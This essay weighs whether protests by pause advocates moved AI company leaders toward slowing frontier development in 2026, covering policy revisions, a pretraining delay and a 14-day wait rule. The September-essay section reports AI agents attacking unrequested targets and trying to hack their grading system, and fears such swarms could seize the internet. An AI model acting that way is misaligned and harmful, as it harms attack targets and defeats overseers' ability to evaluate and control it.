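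It is unclear whether Chang knew about the hunger strike. In the part of the exchange that Wright quotes, neither Chang nor Hassabis mentions Trazzi, the strike or the documentary Trazzi had released earlier that month. Her question resembled Trazzi's demand, because both were conditional on every other company stopping. But Hassabis had been saying for years that a pause by only some developers was useless, so an interviewer would naturally have asked what he would do if everyone agreed.

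### Anthropic's changing promises

In February 2026, a month after Davos, Anthropic moved away from a conditional pause. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable, and reportedly dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In one respect, that commitment was stronger than what Trazzi was asking for, because Anthropic would have had to stop even if its rivals carried on.

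Protest is an unlikely reason for the revision, since Guido Reichstadter had been outside the office five months earlier demanding that the company stop. The view Amodei had expressed at Davos, that Anthropic couldn't slow down while others kept going, explains the change more easily.

In the middle of the year, Anthropic raised a conditional version of a pause in a paper on recursive self-improvement. Robert Wright discussed the paper on a podcast, and The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* summarises his complaint. He credited Anthropic with finally signalling that a slowdown might be necessary, but objected that the company had only suggested research into how a pause could work. He said the idea must have occurred to Anthropic before.

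The Anthropic Institute post that Sloan quoted after the July march, probably the same paper, came closer to the marchers' demand than anything else a company is known to have published. According to the post, Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This covered both the condition about rivals and the need for verification. But "would expect to" is a prediction about the company's own behaviour, and Trazzi had long argued that such predictions aren't promises, since Anthropic could continue development after everyone else had stopped and say only that its expectations had changed.

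### Hassabis's watchdog and the employees' statement

Three days after the July march, Hassabis published a plan for an industry-funded body that would oversee frontier AI and answer to the US government. Companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If the body found major risks, the frontier companies could coordinate a "slowdown".

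The march can't have prompted Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he had spent months quietly building support for it among Trump administration officials, European officials and the heads of other AI companies. The hunger strike was early enough to have influenced him, but the concerns he described were cyberattacks, which he called "warning shots", and the biological and nuclear threats he expected to follow.

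The plan was also quite different from a conditional pause. Trazzi wanted Google DeepMind to stop if its rivals stopped, while Hassabis wanted a slowdown to begin when testers found something dangerous. Hassabis's plan was closer to a suggestion Mikhail Samin had made during the strike, that Trazzi should ask the company to call on the government to stop everyone.

Employees of frontier AI companies also published a statement that month, called "Pacing the Frontier". It was apparently modest, since NonZero Newsletter (2026) listed whether it had been "too small an ask" among the topics of Wright's July 30 interview with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US. Protesters had been talking about pausing, stopping and freezing, but company leaders took up the statement's word, "pacing".

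### Amodei's September essay

On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' statement.

"Two things have convinced me," Amodei wrote, and both concerned AI itself rather than protest. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over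 the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He admitted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

He also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown before. He argued that the pause protesters wanted in 2023 made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, he said, so an extra year or two would now be valuable.

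Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for frontier companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

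The last two steps resemble the marchers' demand, because all developers would slow down together under some form of verification. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also didn't say what Anthropic would do if all its rivals agreed to stop, which the marchers had been asking him since March. The first step was a commitment, and it provided something like the auditors the marchers demanded, though the auditors would have no pause to enforce.

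### The march to City Hall

Stop the AI Race responded within days by announcing a march for Thursday, September 17. It said it was marching because Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both called for government intervention on pacing and the federal government hadn't answered. The marchers would go from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco's City Hall. The group wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city, and it invited employees of the companies to join.

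In this case the company leaders' statements prompted the protest. Altman's call, like Amodei's, was a stated position, and the organisers evidently considered neither enough. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that OpenAI had also just postponed its plans to sell shares to the public.

Torrez reported that about two dozen people had turned out that morning. It is unclear how many went on to City Hall, and the city is not known to have declared an emergency. A local pause would also have been very different from the one Trazzi had first asked for, because it would have stopped work only in San Francisco. Rivals elsewhere could have kept working, which his condition about rivals was meant to prevent.

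### The training delay

Amodei announced a more concrete step on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, and that the company had decided to hold itself to a higher standard.

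Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule about recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

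The delay was a partial concession because it moved Anthropic toward what the protesters wanted. It went further than a conditional pause in one respect, since Anthropic didn't wait for anyone else. But it applied to one stage of one model's development and was due to end in January, while research on more capable models continued.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI would be so great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He didn't say whether this would depend on what its rivals did.

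In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how far the measures would set back dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Using the project's model, Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay.

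In the same model, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei had suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

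### How each step compares with the demand

| Date | Step | Kind | Compared with a conditional pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Hassabis says he would probably advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing | Stated position | Similar condition, but no promise about Google DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Amodei says he and Hassabis could work something out if China couldn't buy advanced chips | Stated position | Different condition, and no mention of a pause |
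| February 2026 | Anthropic reportedly drops its earlier pause commitment | Withdrawn commitment | A move away from any binding pause |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did | Stated position | The closest match, but a prediction |
| July 2026 | Hassabis proposes a watchdog and possible coordinated slowdown | Stated position | Begins when testers find risks, not when rivals stop |
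| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress | Stated position | Joint action, but no halt |
| September 2026 | Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators | Commitment, since put into practice | Provides checking without a pause |
| November 2026 | Anthropic announces a training delay | Partial concession | Needs no action by rivals, but is brief and narrow |
| November 2026 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | Commitment, described as an experiment | Closer to the demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement |

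No chief executive is known to have made the full promise that the marchers asked for.

### The organisers' case

The organisers can point out that company leaders came to sound much more like them. In September 2025, three men fasted outside the offices of two companies, and neither company would answer them. A year later, the head of one company wrote that the industry must slow down. The head of the other had by then said he would probably advocate a pause and had proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown.

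The protesters' strategy was to ask one leader for something he might accept, publicise his answer and press his rivals to match it. "Demis has taken the first step," Stop The AI Race wrote before the March protest. "Now it's Elon, Sam and Dario's turn." Even a vague answer from Demis Hassabis helped, because it made the demand sound less extreme and gave the marchers something to quote outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

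The organisers can also argue that protest changed which questions leaders had to answer. Hassabis had talked for years about international cooperation, but Chang got him to say whether he would support a pause if the other companies did. If Trazzi's film or the coverage of his strike led her to ask, the protest led to a public statement even if it didn't change Hassabis's mind. The leaders' failure to credit protesters is only weak evidence against the organisers' argument.

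### The sceptics' case

Some doubt that the leaders gave anything up. Wright called Hassabis's remark "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected the other companies to agree to a pause soon. Dispatches magazine's *AI and Its Discontents* called one June 2026 proposal for monitoring a voluntary slowdown "a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse".

The training delay was a concrete step, but readers of StanislavKrym's post on the LessWrong forum disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that it would be egregious to use such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, and that someone at the company would expose it. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that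 Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

Critics of Anthropic's whole approach consider the measures inadequate even if they are sincere. Lifland wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about an international deal. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic competes at the frontier so that its good practices spread to other companies. Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices Anthropic wants to spread are still "woefully inadequate".

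Other sceptics accept that leaders moved toward a conditional pause but doubt that the protests were the reason. Hassabis had held much of his position since 2022, and Amodei attributed his change of mind to events in the summer of 2026. Anthropic dropped its most binding promise to pause after the hunger strike and before the first march to its offices, the opposite of what one would expect if the organisers' account were right.

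### Other reasons the leaders may have moved

Accidents and faster progress explain Amodei's September essay better than the marches do. METR published its investigation of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident on August 26, less than three weeks before the essay. Amodei had some reason to emphasise a rival's failure, but he also admitted incidents at his own company, which makes his explanation more believable.

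Employees probably influenced Amodei too, since he took his essay's central phrase from the July statement and linked to it. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay appeared, and colleagues had publicly agreed with him. Amodei may well have been drafting the essay already, in which case the resignation could have hurried him without changing his conclusions.

In his November essay, Amodei also described how he thinks AI companies influence one another. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He added that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a company may care more about losing a recruit than about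 a protest outside its office, though a protest that discouraged recruits could also influence it.

Public opinion is harder to separate from protest, because protests are one way the public expresses it. Hassabis made his remark about a slower pace in an answer about popular backlash, but he mentioned fears about jobs, whereas the hunger strikers had been warning about extinction.

Anthropic also had reason to expect regulation. Lotz noted that when Amodei announced the delay, control of Congress was about to change hands and demands for new restrictions were growing. One LessWrong commenter observed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress was seated, and feared that the delay was a "fake out". Amodei used the same essay to propose a federal law with five principles, and he could argue for it more credibly if Anthropic was already following some of them. But he also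 opposed letting a federal law override most stronger state laws, and a company that mainly wanted to avoid regulation would probably have welcomed such an override.

Commercial interest could have pushed Anthropic either way. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dearnaley suspected that Anthropic could withstand the delay. He thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, and that Chinese companies were falling behind because it had become harder for them to train on American models' outputs. A slowdown that bound everyone would hurt Anthropic even less, since a leading company could keep its position. This gives Anthropic a commercial motive to support joint pacing, though not to start slowing down on its own.

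### Applying the tests of cause

Hassabis very likely knew about Trazzi's demand before Davos, because Trazzi had fasted outside his office and a colleague had reportedly passed on the letter. The strike could therefore have influenced him, but his answer is weak evidence that it did, because he had been open to a pause since 2022 and would probably have said "I think so" without any protest. The strike could more plausibly have influenced Chang's question, and an email or production note from Bloomberg might show whether it did.

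The most distinctive part of the protesters' demand is that a chief executive promise to stop if every rival stops. Anthropic's mid-2026 statement comes close to such a promise, and the timing is consistent with the protests having influenced it, since marchers had made the demand outside its headquarters in March. But Amodei was already saying in January that he would prefer a slower pace and needed an enforceable agreement. The marches may have encouraged Anthropic to put the idea in writing. A draft from before March would be strong evidence against this, but no drafts are public.

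The evidence that protest influenced the September essay is weaker. Amodei took his wording from employees and his reasons from the summer's events, and he ruled out a halt. Altman called for government intervention within days of the essay. The two companies had faced different protests, blockades at OpenAI and a long hunger strike at Anthropic, so their leaders acting in the same week suggests a common cause. The incident that worried the whole industry is a more likely cause than either company's protesters.

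The protest closest to the training delay took place on November 19, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to ‘please stop’* (2026) put the crowd at about 150, roughly a third of them journalists. Anthropic had been due to begin pretraining in November, and Amodei said it decided on the delay "recently", so the decision could have come before or after the protest. The protesters chanted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), but none is known to have asked for a six-week delay or for better security for model weights.

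The 14-day wait matches that chant more closely, but the protesters' links to earlier research make it harder to tell whether the protest prompted it. Lauren Mangla, one of the organisers of the Ban RSI protest, belongs to the AI Futures Project, and the project's director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke first. The project had already published proposals for similar waiting periods. If Anthropic got the idea from the project, it could have done so by reading this research, and the protest 11 days before the announcement would have had little to do with it. Kokotajlo and Coxon, who also spoke, had both worked at frontier companies, so some of the concern voiced at the protest had started inside those companies.
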